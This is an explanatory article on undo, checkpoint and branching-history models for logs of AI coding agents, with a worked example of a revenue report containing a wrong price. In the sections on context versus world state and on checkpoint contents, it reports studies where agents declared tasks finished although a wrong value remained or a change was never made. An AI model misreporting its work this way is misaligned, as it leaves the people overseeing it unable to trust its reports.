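# Selective undo and history models for AI agent action logs

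## What an undo history records, and what an agent's log records

Undo is a command that takes back an earlier action in a computer program. Brown University's File Retrieval and Editing System, begun in 1968, was reportedly the first system to offer it, and in the 1980s editors began to let people take back a whole series of actions. This linear undo works strictly backwards, so a user who notices a mistake four actions late has to undo four good actions to reach it. Selective undo takes back a chosen earlier action and keeps the later ones. In 1994 Berlage observed in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that people cannot undo one command in a linear history without undoing every command after it, however long the history is.

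AI agents have brought the problem back on a larger scale. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task on its own by editing files, running commands and calling online services, sometimes taking hundreds of actions before it reports back. The program keeps a log of these actions, but when somebody later finds one bad action in the middle of good work, the log often lacks the information needed to undo only that action.

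### What undo needs

A step is one recorded action by a user or an agent, such as an edit, a command or a tool call. The history is the ordered record of steps that undo works on. Undo also needs a way to recover what was there before a step. This can be an inverse, which is an action that restores exactly what the step changed, or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the state at one point in the history.

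Suppose a note has two lines. Step A changes the meeting day from Monday to Friday, and step B then corrects the spelling of a name. For step A, a history built on inverses stores the line number, the old word and the new word. A history built on checkpoints stores a copy of both lines from just before the step.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Dear Ana, | The meeting is on Monday. |
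| After step A | Dear Ana, | The meeting is on Friday. |
| After step B | Dear Anna, | The meeting is on Friday. |
| Inverse of step A, applied after step B | Dear Anna, | The meeting is on Monday. |
| Checkpoint from before step A, put back after step B | Dear Ana, | The meeting is on Monday. |

If the user undoes step B and then step A, both methods produce the same text. The results differ only when the user undoes step A alone. Applying the inverse then changes one word, while restoring the checkpoint also brings back the misspelt name. But a program often can't work out the inverse from the command alone. To reverse "delete line 2", for example, it must have kept the deleted words.

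A history also has to separate the user's actions from the commands still in effect. In *Reflections on Undo*, Mancini, Dix and Levialdi illustrate this with an older model by Archer, Conway and Schneider. A user types "hi", types "everybody", and presses undo. The user history now holds all three actions, including the undo, and it only grows. The active script, which lists the commands that count as having happened, holds only the typing of "hi", so the screen shows only "hi". A pending script keeps "everybody" in case the user wants it back.

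Mancini and colleagues give a short proof that undo cannot fully work as just another command. Suppose undo cancels whatever came before it, even another undo. From the same starting state, a user could do *a* and undo it, or do *b* and undo it, and either way the system is back at the start. A second undo must cancel the first, so it has to produce the result of *a*, and by the same reasoning the result of *b*, which means the two results are identical. Since *a* and *b* were arbitrary, the system can have at most two states. Real programs avoid this limit because their full state includes the history as well as the document, and an undo that restores the document does not restore the history. This difference matters much more with an agent, because the model reads the history before it acts again.

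### How an agent runs, and what it logs

Most current agents repeat a cycle that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out. The model writes a thought, takes an action, and reads an observation, which is whatever the action returned. In the paper's notation, the model chooses action $a_t$ based on $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the sequence of all observations and actions so far. A thought changes nothing outside the model and only adds text for the model to read later.

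*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin prints sample records from a run whose task is to add a diagram to a project's README file. One record holds a summary of the model's reasoning. The next holds the tool's name, its arguments (a command that displays the file, and the folder to run it in) and an identifier. The record after that holds the tool's output and the same identifier.

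None of these records has a field for what a command overwrote. This doesn't matter when the command only displays a file, but a command that replaced the whole file would leave records of the same shape. The records give the model what it needs to continue, but undo also requires a record of what was overwritten.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, that does so using both methods from the two-line note. OpenDev keeps an operation log of file changes, separate from the conversation transcript. Each entry contains the type of operation (create, modify or delete), the file's path, the time, an identifier and the file's content before the change. The basic undo reverses the latest entry by deleting a file that the agent created, or restoring the old content of one that it modified or deleted. But the log covers only changes that the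 agent makes with its own file tools. If the agent runs a shell command to install a package, and the installer rewrites another file, the log has no entry for that change. So OpenDev also takes a checkpoint at every step that modifies files, saving the state of the project folder in a hidden repository of Git, the standard version-control program. Undo can then restore whatever differs from the saved state.

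Few systems go this far. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of memory and state in language-model agents, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and that count includes operations as different as correcting a stored fact and reversing a payment. The survey also points out that the system must record what a reversal will need at the moment the agent acts, because it may be too late to collect it afterwards. This applies to every method of undo.

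### Context and world state

An agent's steps change both its context and the world state. The context is the text a language model reads before its next step, including the record of earlier steps. The world state is everything outside the model that the agent's steps change, such as files, databases, accounts and sent messages. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well agents recover from faults, makes the same distinction within a single tool call, between a return, which goes into the agent's context, and a side effect, which alters something like a database row or an account balance.

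*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) notes that a system can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, because the context is only data, but can restore the world only as far as the agent's actions can be undone. The paper sorts actions into four classes on this basis. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rewind menu in Claude Code, a coding agent, can restore the code, the conversation, or both. Restoring only the code leaves the model with a conversation about edits that are no longer in the files, while restoring only the conversation leaves edits in the files that the model has no record of making.

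Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that an agent's record describes the world, but nothing enforces that the description is correct. Deleting an error from the record does not undo its effect on the world. Their source material includes 1,074 runs in which an agent declared itself finished on a benchmark that involves looking up values and committing them to a grid. In 393 of those runs, the world held a wrong value and the agent's record contained a receipt confirming that the value had been set. Searching the log for failed steps would have missed these errors, because a success message is evidence only that a call went through.

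The context also differs from the log. Bolin explains that when a long run exceeds the amount of text a model can read at once, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list. Claude Code can likewise summarize part of a conversation while keeping the original messages in its transcript. A person reading the full log may therefore see details that are no longer in the model's context.

### Where an agent's log departs from an editor's history

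A text editor's history covers one document, and the editor performs every step in it. An agent's steps reach many systems, each with its own rules about what can be undone. Codex can call tools on outside servers, but its sandbox, the restricted area that limits what a command can touch, applies only to its own shell tool. Claude Code's checkpoints cover edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes that shell commands make to files. This is why *Can You Undo It?* (2026) says that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. A sound claim of restoration needs the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so and protection for later work, and it has to exclude effects that nobody can reverse. Such effects seem to be rare. Anthropic's research on how people use agents found that most actions are low-risk and reversible,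 and that only a tiny fraction have irreversible consequences, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A typical step can therefore probably be undone, though the means of undoing it may be missing from the log or outside any one program's control.

The two records also differ in how each step is chosen. In an editor, the user decides what to do next, and the program has no part in the decision. A model generates an agent's next step from a context that includes the earlier ones. Once a bad step is in the context, it may influence every later step, at least until a summary drops it. The log shows what text the model was given, but not which parts of that text influenced the step. Bui encountered a smaller version of this problem in OpenDev, which had to determine which tool calls in a batch could run at the same time. Automatic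 detection of dependencies proved unreliable, so the agent now declares whether the calls must run in order.

The person who wants to undo an agent's steps did not perform them. Research on shared editors dealt with a milder form of this problem. Prakash and Knister's *Undoing Actions in Collaborative Work* argues that mistakes are more likely when people lack full awareness of each other's intentions, and that undo designed for a single user does not readily carry over to group work. Their framework, developed further in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (1994), lets users reverse their own changes. Someone who wants to reverse an agent's changes first has to find out what they were.

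An agent's log can be a lot to read. In the study for *Atlas* (2026), 14 people reviewed an agent's research runs, which lasted 83.9 minutes on average and contained about 170 artifacts each, many of them retrieved literature. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about what an agent had done, what it had produced and how it had spent its time. They got 80% right with a standard dashboard and 93% with an interface built for the purpose. The sample was small, but these questions only required looking things up, and deciding which steps to undo is presumably harder.

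### A run with one bad step

In a hypothetical run, a company's settings file correctly gives the price of a product as 25, and an agent is preparing a revenue report for a client.

| Step | What the agent does | What changes in the world | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that the company expects to sell 1,000 units | Nothing | Good |
| 2 | Changes the price from 25 to 20 | Settings file | Bad |
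| 3 | Writes a report giving revenue of 20,000 | New report | Carries the error |
| 4 | Fixes a typo in another file | That file | Good |
| 5 | Adds a currency field to the settings file | Settings file | Good |
| 6 | Emails the report to the client | The client's inbox | Carries the error |
| 7 | Adds an unrelated test | New test | Good |

The revenue should have been 25,000, but step 3 multiplied 1,000 units by the wrong price from step 2. A later step has a dependency on an earlier one if it used the earlier step's result, so step 3 depends on step 2, and step 6 depends on step 3 and therefore also on step 2. File names don't reliably show these dependencies, since step 5 edits the same file as step 2 but doesn't use the price, and step 3 uses the price but writes a different file. Cascading undo is selective undo that also undoes the steps that depend on the chosen one. Here, undoing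 step 2 would also undo steps 3 and 6.

A conflict occurs when a later step has changed the same thing, making the result of a selective undo unclear. The log has no conflict over the price. It would have one if step 5 had raised the price from 20 to 22, because undoing step 2 could then mean either restoring 25 or keeping 22. The email is a different problem because no command can make the client forget it. The remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets an effect that cannot be exactly reversed, such as a second email with the right figure.

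The agent's context needs correcting too. If someone manually changes the price in the settings file from 20 back to 25, the file is right again, but the context still contains a successful change to 20 and a report based on it.

Four methods could be applied to this log. Linear undo, or rewind, undoes steps in reverse order, from step 7 back through step 2, so removing the bad step also removes the five after it. A branching history returns to the same point but keeps the history as a tree, with steps 2 to 7 on one branch and new work on another. The inverse model of selective undo applies the inverse of step 2 to the present state, changing the price from 20 back to 25 in the current settings file. The script model of selective undo re-runs the history as if step 2 had never happened, starting from the state after step 1 and repeating steps 3 to 7 with the price at 25.

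## Rewinding to an earlier point and discarding everything after it

Linear undo is the simplest of the four methods, and several coding agents now offer a version of it. A program can implement it with two stacks, which are lists where the last entry added is the first one removed.

- When the user does something new, the program carries out the step, puts it on the undo stack and empties the redo stack.
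- When the user presses undo, the program takes the top step off the undo stack, applies its inverse and puts the step on the redo stack.
- When the user presses redo, the program takes the top step off the redo stack, carries it out again and puts it back on the undo stack.

Undoing the newest step first guarantees that every stored inverse works. An inverse is certain to be correct only in the state that its step left behind, and this order ensures that the document is in that state when the inverse runs. Redo has the same guarantee until the user does something new. Suppose someone types A, B and C, undoes C and B, and then types D. The redo stack still holds B and C, but the program recorded them for a document without D, so it discards them, whereas a branching history would keep them.

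OpenDev's basic undo treats its log of an agent's file changes as an undo stack. Bui reports that the stack holds at most 50 operations, dropping the oldest first, and that this limit has caused no trouble because users rarely go back further than the last dozen. In the run with the wrong price, the stack would contain steps 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, since step 1 only read something and step 6 sent an email. The user would have to undo five times to restore the right price, and none of those undos would mention the email.

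### Checkpoint restore in current coding tools

Undoing steps one at a time is tedious after a long run, so coding tools let people jump to a checkpoint. This has the same result as emptying the undo stack down to that point, provided that the checkpoint covers everything the later steps changed. None of the four tools below fully meets that condition. The table draws on current documentation from Anthropic; *Checkpoints and rewind* for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent; *Review and revert agent changes* for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor; and Bui's account of OpenDev's hidden Git repository.

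| Tool | When it saves a checkpoint | What a restore brings back | What a restore leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files, conversation or both | Changes by shell commands, most edits by subagents, linked files |
| Kiro | At each user prompt | Files and conversation together | Changes by shell commands and external tools |
| VS Code | Before each user request | Files and conversation together | Effects of terminal commands, network requests, deployments and external services |
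| OpenDev | At each step that modifies files | Files in the project folder | Files that the project tells Git to ignore, anything outside the folder |

Claude Code limits how long people can wait before rewinding. It keeps file copies for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Three of these tools save one checkpoint per prompt, and a single prompt can set off hundreds of steps. If the whole revenue report came from one prompt, the last checkpoint before the bad price dates from before step 1. Going back that far loses nothing extra here, because step 1 changed no files. But if the agent had fixed the typo first, the restore would have removed that fix too.

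Checkpoints also limit which combinations of work a person can keep. In its guide to the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Anthropic gives the example of one prompt that refactors a file and a second that adds tests. Rewinding to the second prompt keeps the refactoring and removes the tests. Rewinding can't keep the tests and remove the refactoring, because the files were never in that state.

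A rewind can remove the user's work as well as the agent's. If the user edits a file by hand or runs a formatting tool on it after Kiro has saved a copy, restoring the checkpoint discards those changes.

Kiro's command-line version has an experimental feature that is slightly more selective. According to Kiro's *Checkpointing*, the tool saves checkpoints for each turn of the conversation and for individual tool calls, and it offers two kinds of restore. A hard restore makes the folder match the checkpoint exactly. The default restore reverts changed and deleted files but keeps any file the agent created after the checkpoint. In the example run, the default restore would keep both the good test from step 7 and the report with the wrong revenue, because both are new files.

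### What a checkpoint has to contain

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested how much it matters what a checkpoint covers. They used sandboxes from Daytona, a company that provides isolated machines for agents. A full snapshot of a machine captures its files, installed packages, databases and running services. For one experiment, they built a repair task in which the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the project's Git repository. They froze the machine partway through and started new agents from three points. Each point got five attempts, with the same budget of 200,000 tokens.

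Agents that started from the full snapshot solved the task four times out of five. Agents that received only the saved code changes never solved it, and neither did agents that started from scratch. In the one failure from a full snapshot, the database was there, but the agent read the remaining change and declared the task complete without making it.

The task was artificial, so this result shows that a file checkpoint can miss the part that matters, but not how often. On five ordinary tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, returning to promising snapshots did worse than starting over. With a million tokens per trial, it solved 6 of 25 trials, while fresh attempts solved 17. Graviet works for Daytona, so this result goes against the company's interest.

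One cause was that the new agent inherited the machine without the old agent's context. In one case it used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, and much of that work was finding out what the old agent had been doing. A successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 tokens over 11 steps. Tools that restore the conversation along with the files should avoid some of this extra work. Another cause was that the software used crude signs of progress, such as file edits and test runs, to choose which snapshot to return to. The choice is much easier for a person who has already found the bad step, so a deliberate rewind would probably do better than 6 out of 25.

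### The case for discarding later work

A rewind returns to a state that existed before. If the tests passed at that point, they should pass again, at least when the checkpoint covers everything they use. Selective undo can create combinations that nobody has run. For example, changing only the price back to 25 makes the settings file in the company folder inconsistent with the revenue report.

Rewinding only helps if it goes back far enough, because an earlier state can also be flawed. Graviet and Shah found that when a snapshot contained a plausible but wrong implementation, the new agent often kept editing around it instead of reconsidering it.

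The stronger argument for rewinding is that it doesn't require working out which steps depend on which. A step can only use results that already exist, so every step that depends on step 2 comes after it, and discarding everything from step 2 onwards removes them all. Not having to trace dependencies matters more with an agent than with an editor, because an agent's log doesn't show which earlier steps influenced a later one. If the tool restores the conversation as well as the files, it removes even the influences that nobody could have traced. The guarantee fails only for effects that the checkpoint doesn't cover, such as the email.

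Sometimes an agent's later work is the problem. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 16,758 runs in which coding agents tried to fix real software issues with known solutions. It examines in detail 914 failed runs in which one agent, SWE-Agent, edited the right functions but still ended with a wrong fix. In 363 of them, the agent abandoned or broke its earlier progress. In 266 of those, it edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived into the final version. In the other 97, it made an edit that overlapped substantially with the known fix, then later overwrote or damaged that edit.

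Five of those 97 edits matched the known fix exactly. Kim and colleagues restored them and ran the full test suite, and all five passed. Another 25 were nearly identical to the known fix. Rewinding is what the user needs in runs like these, because the edits after the correct one only did damage.

Five or even thirty runs out of 914 is a small share, and the researchers found the right moment by comparing each edit with a solution that a real user wouldn't have. They suggest that an agent could instead freeze an edit once it passes the existing tests. The runs came from GPT-5 and Qwen3 models, which newer models have since overtaken. Good edits were no more likely to be lost in long runs than in short ones, so long contexts don't seem to explain the problem. A tool that saved checkpoints only late in a run would therefore miss some of these cases.

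### Earliest-Conflict Rollback

A person or program that decides to rewind must choose how far. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for a closely related case, where a user changes the request while the agent is working and the agent must decide how much of its work to keep. The rule relies on their four classes of action. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing in the world. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action, such as sending an email, can only be compensated for. An irreversible action cannot reasonably be remedied.

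Suppose the agent has taken $n$ steps and keeps the first $k$. The cost of the rewind is

$$C(k) = C_{\text{comp}}(k) + C_{\text{waste}}(k),$$

where $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of undoing or compensating the discarded steps and $C_{\text{waste}}$ is the work that went into them. Zhai and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The first $k$ steps fit the new request if and only if every compensable or irreversible step among them is still valid.
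2. Keeping fewer steps never lowers $C_{\text{comp}}$.
3. Keeping fewer steps never lowers $C_{\text{waste}}$.

Let $i_{\text{bad}}$ be the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request. By the first assumption, the agent can't keep that step, so $k$ can be at most $i_{\text{bad}} - 1$. By the other two, choosing a smaller $k$ never lowers the cost. Therefore $k^* = i_{\text{bad}} - 1$ is optimal, which means rewinding to just before the earliest conflict. The published proof slightly overstates this result by calling the choice unique. It treats the cost as strictly higher for every smaller $k$, but the assumptions only guarantee that the cost is no lower, so a smaller $k$ could tie.

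The algorithm scans the run from the start and asks a language model whether each compensable or irreversible step still fits the request. At the first conflict it stops, undoes or compensates that step and everything after it, cuts the context back to the same point, and lets the agent plan again. As printed, it applies the inverses from oldest to newest, but linear undo requires newest to oldest. If one discarded step changed a value from 1 to 2 and a later one changed it from 2 to 3, the value would end up at 2 instead of 1.

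Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps in which an agent plans an event, arranges travel or publishes a report. The agent used DeepSeek-V3, and a second instance of the model scored the results from 1 to 5. Each method had 144 runs.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
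| Know the change from the start (an ideal case) | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Earliest-Conflict Rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Add the change to the request and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The rule came close to a full restart on quality, with a difference within the margin of error. It discarded about a fifteenth as many steps as restarting but still used more tokens. The result depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, below the 2.48 for a restart and about the same as the 2.08 for ignoring the change.

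The benchmark is also an easy test of how much work a rewind saves, because the change arrives immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible step and directly contradicts it, leaving almost no later work to lose. When the change came later, in runs with a simulated model, the rule lost about two steps instead of about half a step, while a restart lost more than seven. None of these runs tests whether the agent could have kept a good step that came after the conflict.

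The theorem identifies the best rewind but doesn't show that rewinding is the best response. It compares only the ways of keeping the first $k$ steps. A run of seven steps has eight of those, but there are 128 ways to choose which steps to keep. In the revenue run, the best of the 128 is to keep steps 1, 4, 5 and 7, which no choice of $k$ allows.

The rule also handles the bad step poorly. Suppose the user in the revenue run says after step 7 that the price should have stayed at 25. Steps 2 to 5 are reversible or harmless, so the scan passes over them and stops at the email in step 6. The algorithm then sends a correction, deletes the good test from step 7, and keeps the wrong price and the report based on it. The agent has to notice both when it plans again. This follows from the first assumption, which treats reversible steps as harmless because the agent can always change them later. That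 is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but it leaves the most important repair to the model that made the mistake. The correction also goes out before the agent plans again, when the only revenue figure in the files is still the wrong one.

### Restore points that protect finished work

Another way to choose a restore point is to check whether later work has already relied on what the rewind would remove. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. One subtask reads people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another picks a time and sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to be outdated, the system can easily rewind the calendar subtask and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out and may be for a time that the new run doesn't propose.

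DART works on agents whose tasks have an explicit structure of subtasks. People review in advance what each subtask reads and produces, when its result counts as complete, and which of its effects the system may roll back. When a step fails, DART first identifies the subtask it belongs to. It considers only restore points inside that subtask, and a point counts as recoverable only if it passes four tests:

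- The system can still tell which subtask the point belongs to.
- The subtask has reached a complete result that other subtasks can use.
- Resuming from the point repeats work only within that subtask.
- The rules on effects allow a rollback to that point.

DART saves a checkpoint when a subtask starts and another when its result is complete. It restores the latest checkpoint it can return to without invalidating finished work elsewhere or rewinding past a forbidden effect. If no checkpoint qualifies, it reruns the whole task.

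Yang and colleagues tested this in navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks, including cases where later work already relied on the failed subtask. DART recovered in all of these and typically repeated one or two actions, while rerunning the whole task repeated 16 to 29. Going back to the start of the subtask failed in all three domains. In one scheduling case, the built-in checkpoints of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, also failed. In an audit of 47 recovery decisions, none of the 35 rollbacks that DART allowed was unsafe, and DART correctly blocked the other 12.

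These results depend on people defining the subtasks and their rules beforehand. *AgentRewind* (2026), which presents a system that restores an agent's context and environment together, points out that this requirement limits DART on open-ended runs. DART also responds only to failures it can observe, such as a tool error or a timeout. In the revenue run, the change to the price succeeded, so nothing would have triggered a recovery. If someone had flagged the change, DART would have restarted the whole task instead of rewinding only the price, because the report had already used it.

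### What the rewind costs in the revenue run

Rewinding to just before step 2 removes the wrong price and the report based on it. It also removes the typo fix in step 4, the currency field in step 5 and the test in step 7, all of which were good. In general, if the bad step is number $k$ of $n$ and $d$ later steps depend on it, a rewind discards $n - k - d$ steps unrelated to the mistake. Here that is $7 - 2 - 2 = 3$. If the agent had continued to step 50 without using the price again, the rewind would discard 46 unrelated steps.

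The table compares this rewind with Kiro's default restore and Earliest-Conflict Rollback. It assumes that Kiro had a checkpoint from just before step 2 and made all the file changes with its own tools.

| Step | What the user wants | Full rewind to before step 2 | Kiro's default restore | Earliest-Conflict Rollback, before replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Wrong price | Remove | Removed | Removed | Kept |
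| 3. Wrong report | Remove | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| 4. Typo fix | Keep | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| 5. Currency field | Keep | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| 6. Email | Correct | Untouched | Untouched | Compensated |
| 7. New test | Keep | Lost | Kept | Lost |

For three small steps, the full rewind may still be the sensible choice, because an agent could repeat them in minutes and a person could easily take longer to check which steps depend on the price. But the agent may write a different test the second time, perhaps with a new mistake, and someone has to review the work again. If the tool rewinds the conversation along with the files, the agent also loses its record of having emailed the report, and may send the new one without mentioning that it replaces the old.

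Some users want to keep part of an agent's work. In *Version History / Selective Restore for Agent Edits*, a request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complains that the choice is often between keeping all of an agent's changes and undoing all of them. A single request is evidence that the demand exists, but not of how common it is. In the user's main example, an agent makes four edits, and they want to keep the first two and drop the last two. Despite the request's title, this is a linear case, which a rewind could handle with a checkpoint after every edit. In some sessions, VS Code already lets people undo a single pending edit without rewinding the conversation. The Cursor user also asks for a way to return to a version after undoing it by accident, which no rewind provides.

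## Branching histories that keep every abandoned path

A branching history stores states as a tree, which preserves steps that linear undo discards. Suppose someone types A, B and C, undoes C and B, and then types D. Linear undo discards B and C, but a branching history keeps them. Undo moves the user from the current state to its parent without deleting anything, and a new step adds a child to the current state, even if that state already has one. After D, the state containing only A has two children, one leading through B to C and the other created by D. Redo can therefore no longer be a single command, because a redo from A must specify which child to follow.

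### Skipping a step while redoing

In 1984 Jeffrey Vitter proposed US&R (undo, skip and redo), a model that can also remove a step from the middle of a history. The user undoes the unwanted step and everything after it, skips the unwanted step, and redoes the later ones. The triadic model, whose commands are undo, redo and rotate, gets the same result with two lists, one of steps done and one of steps waiting for redo. Rotate moves the last entry of the redo list to the front, so that it is redone next. The table shows how a user removes A from the sequence A, B, C in each model.

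| Stage | US&R | Triadic model |
|---|---|---|
| Undo three times | A, B and C wait for redo | Redo list: A, B, C |
| Get past A | Skip A | Rotate twice: C, A, B, then B, C, A |
| Redo twice | B and C are back, and A is marked as skipped | B and C are back, and A stays in the redo list |

US&R records where A used to be. The triadic model doesn't, because rotating scrambles the order of the redo list. But the US&R record can become complicated, because a user can redo steps from another branch, which links the branches and turns the tree into a more general graph. Berlage found the commands easy to understand but the resulting structure hard to remember once a user wants to undo more than one step.

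The email aside, a user could repair the files in the revenue run with US&R by undoing the five steps that changed files, skipping the price and the report, and redoing the typo fix, the currency field and the test. However, the user would have to work out without help from the model that the report should be skipped. Redo also runs each step in a state where it never originally ran, and the same problem arises when replaying a history without one step.

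### Trees in editors and other tools

The text editor Vim has kept an undo tree since 2006. One pair of commands moves along the current branch, and another moves through every state of the text in chronological order, across all branches. A user who remembers that a paragraph was fine ten minutes ago can therefore return to it without understanding the tree. By default, Vim keeps only 1,000 changes, so it eventually discards the oldest ones.

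Emacs, another text editor, keeps undone work in a single linear history. Each undo adds a reversing change to the end of that history. Pressing undo repeatedly goes further back, but once the user has done anything else, the next undo starts by reversing the earlier undos. The undo-tree add-on displays the same history as a tree.

Photoshop's non-linear history option keeps the later states that Photoshop would normally delete when a user selects an earlier state of an image and changes it. The new state is added to the end of the list. The user can also delete one state from the middle, which is easily mistaken for selective undo. Suppose the list contains a crop, a blur and a caption, in that order. Deleting the blur state removes the saved copy of the image as it was just after blurring, but the captioned image is still blurred. Selective undo would have removed the blur from the captioned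 image.

A tree that records every small adjustment soon becomes unreadable. *RaivenTracks* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing a tree with an ordinary undo stack. A scientist describes a chart in words, a language model turns the description into a short specification, and the program draws the chart. Each new specification becomes a node in the tree, together with the conversation that led to it. Changes to the chart's settings go on a linear stack of up to 50 entries, and a continuous drag of a slider counts as one entry. Moving to another node resets the stack's starting point.

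Three visualization researchers tried the program by recreating four charts. For the third chart, all of them branched from the first version to reuse its main image. For the fourth, two branched from a version that already contained the histogram they needed, while the other went further back and had to regenerate it. The trees had only four nodes, and one participant expected to get lost in a bigger one. The tasks favoured branching and only one person used the undo stack, so the pilot shows that people can work with this arrangement but not that it saves them time.

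### What it costs to branch a running agent

Each branch of an agent's work needs its own files, and often its own running programs. Copying them all for every branch would be slow, so current systems use copy-on-write. A new branch shares everything with its parent, and the system copies something only when the branch changes it.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) defines a branch context as an isolated set of files and processes. Its filesystem, BranchFS, handles the files. When an agent first edits a file on a branch, BranchFS copies the file into the branch's own folder. To read a file, it checks that folder first, then the folders of the branch's ancestors, and finally the original workspace. It marks each deletion so that an older copy from an ancestor or the workspace doesn't reappear. Wang and Zheng also propose a Linux system call to keep the processes of different branches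 apart, but have not built it yet.

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) branches the agent along with its environment. It stores a run as a trace modelled on Git, with separate records of what the agent intended by each action and what happened. A supervising program can return to any point in the trace and fork the agent's files, processes and context together. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a graphical desktop. It briefly freezes the desktop, rebuilds its processes in a new container and shares their memory, so each branch gets its own windows, cursor and clipboard. It closes connections to outside servers, because a server can't treat two copies of a browser as the same client. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends branching to some remote services by recording a compensating action for each change.

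| System | What a branch contains | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Files | About 0.3 ms to create a branch, for folders of 100 to 10,000 files |
| Shepherd | Files, processes and context | 134 to 143 ms to fork, for environments of 42 MB to 5.8 GB |
| TClone | A whole desktop | About 10 seconds and 9 GB of memory with 16 branches |
| Planarian | Files, processes and a record of remote changes | 1% to 3% more time per task |

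The researchers measured different things, so the rows are not a ranking. Wang and Zheng, for example, timed only the internal operation of BranchFS. When Yu and colleagues tested it on complete agent environments, a fork took 266 to 280 ms. Branching a coding agent still takes little time compared with running its model. A Shepherd fork takes about 2% to 3% as long as one turn of the agent. The branches also begin with identical context, so the model's provider can reuse about 95% of the stored computation for that text.

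Desktops take longer to clone. Huang and colleagues found that with two older methods, copying a virtual machine and saving and restoring a container, the language model accounted for less than half of the total running time, mainly because cloning was so slow. With TClone, whole tasks ran up to 1.9 times as fast as with virtual machine copying and 1.5 times as fast as with the container method.

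### The case for keeping every branch

The best argument for a branching history is that a person can go back without being sure it's the right choice. If someone rewinds the revenue run to before step 2 and then remembers the good test from step 7, the old branch still has the test, along with the record that the agent emailed a report to the client. Someone who picks a poor restore point can move to another point in the tree instead of losing an afternoon's work.

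Branches also allow fair comparisons, because two branches from the same point share everything up to it. Shepherd's workflow optimizer relies on this to test proposed changes to an agent's instructions or code. It forks an old run at the first point the change would affect and re-runs only what follows. In tests on five benchmarks, it got the best score on four and took 27% to 58% less time than MetaHarness, which re-runs the whole task.

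However, Graviet and Shah's experiments showed that returning to saved states doesn't always help, partly because a new agent has to work out what the previous one was doing. Planarian labels each saved state with a description and the outcomes of earlier attempts from it, which should reduce that problem. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved states scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. Games suit this approach unusually well because the score shows immediately whether a retry went better.

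A tree can keep every abandoned path, but many agent systems discard them. In BranchFS, the first branch to commit its changes invalidates all the others. The parent stays read-only until then, which rules out merge conflicts. This design suits an agent that tries several fixes and keeps the first one that passes the tests, but it doesn't help a user who later finds a bad step in the winning branch and wants to look at the alternatives. Shepherd and TClone can also discard failed branches.

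### Choosing a version to branch from

A full tree is only useful if someone can find the right place in it. *GITHARNESS* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a language model. After each successful turn, GitHarness saves a version that pairs the user's full current requirements with the agent's work at that point. When new feedback changes the request, the model can inspect old versions before choosing one. If an old version already meets the new request, GitHarness returns it unchanged. Otherwise the agent builds on the chosen version, or starts from an empty workspace if little is worth reusing. Building on anything but the latest version creates a branch.

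The researchers turned five benchmarks into seven-turn conversations with changing requirements. GitHarness beat simply carrying on in all 30 combinations of model, agent framework and subject. In one set of coding tasks, it solved 74%, compared with 67% for carrying on and 68% for restarting, and used about a quarter as many tokens as carrying on.

When the researchers forced GitHarness to build on the latest version every time, its success rate on those tasks fell 30 points to 44%. That drop probably overstates the benefit of choosing the right version, because 44% is also far below the 67% that the agent managed without GitHarness. Much of the drop probably comes from breaking a system designed around that choice. When GitHarness could choose the version, it beat the ordinary agent by 7 points.

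GitHarness saves only one version per turn, so its history is no finer than that of the coding tools that save one checkpoint per prompt. According to the paper, restoring a compatible version also doesn't guarantee that the agent will preserve all unaffected work. The paper leaves finer dependency tracking to future work.

### Bringing the good steps across

Suppose the user returns to the state after step 1 and starts a new branch there. The typo fix, the currency field and the test remain on the old branch, but the new branch has none of them. Switching branches does not unsend the email to the client. To get the good steps back, the user has to merge the old branch or copy chosen steps from it.

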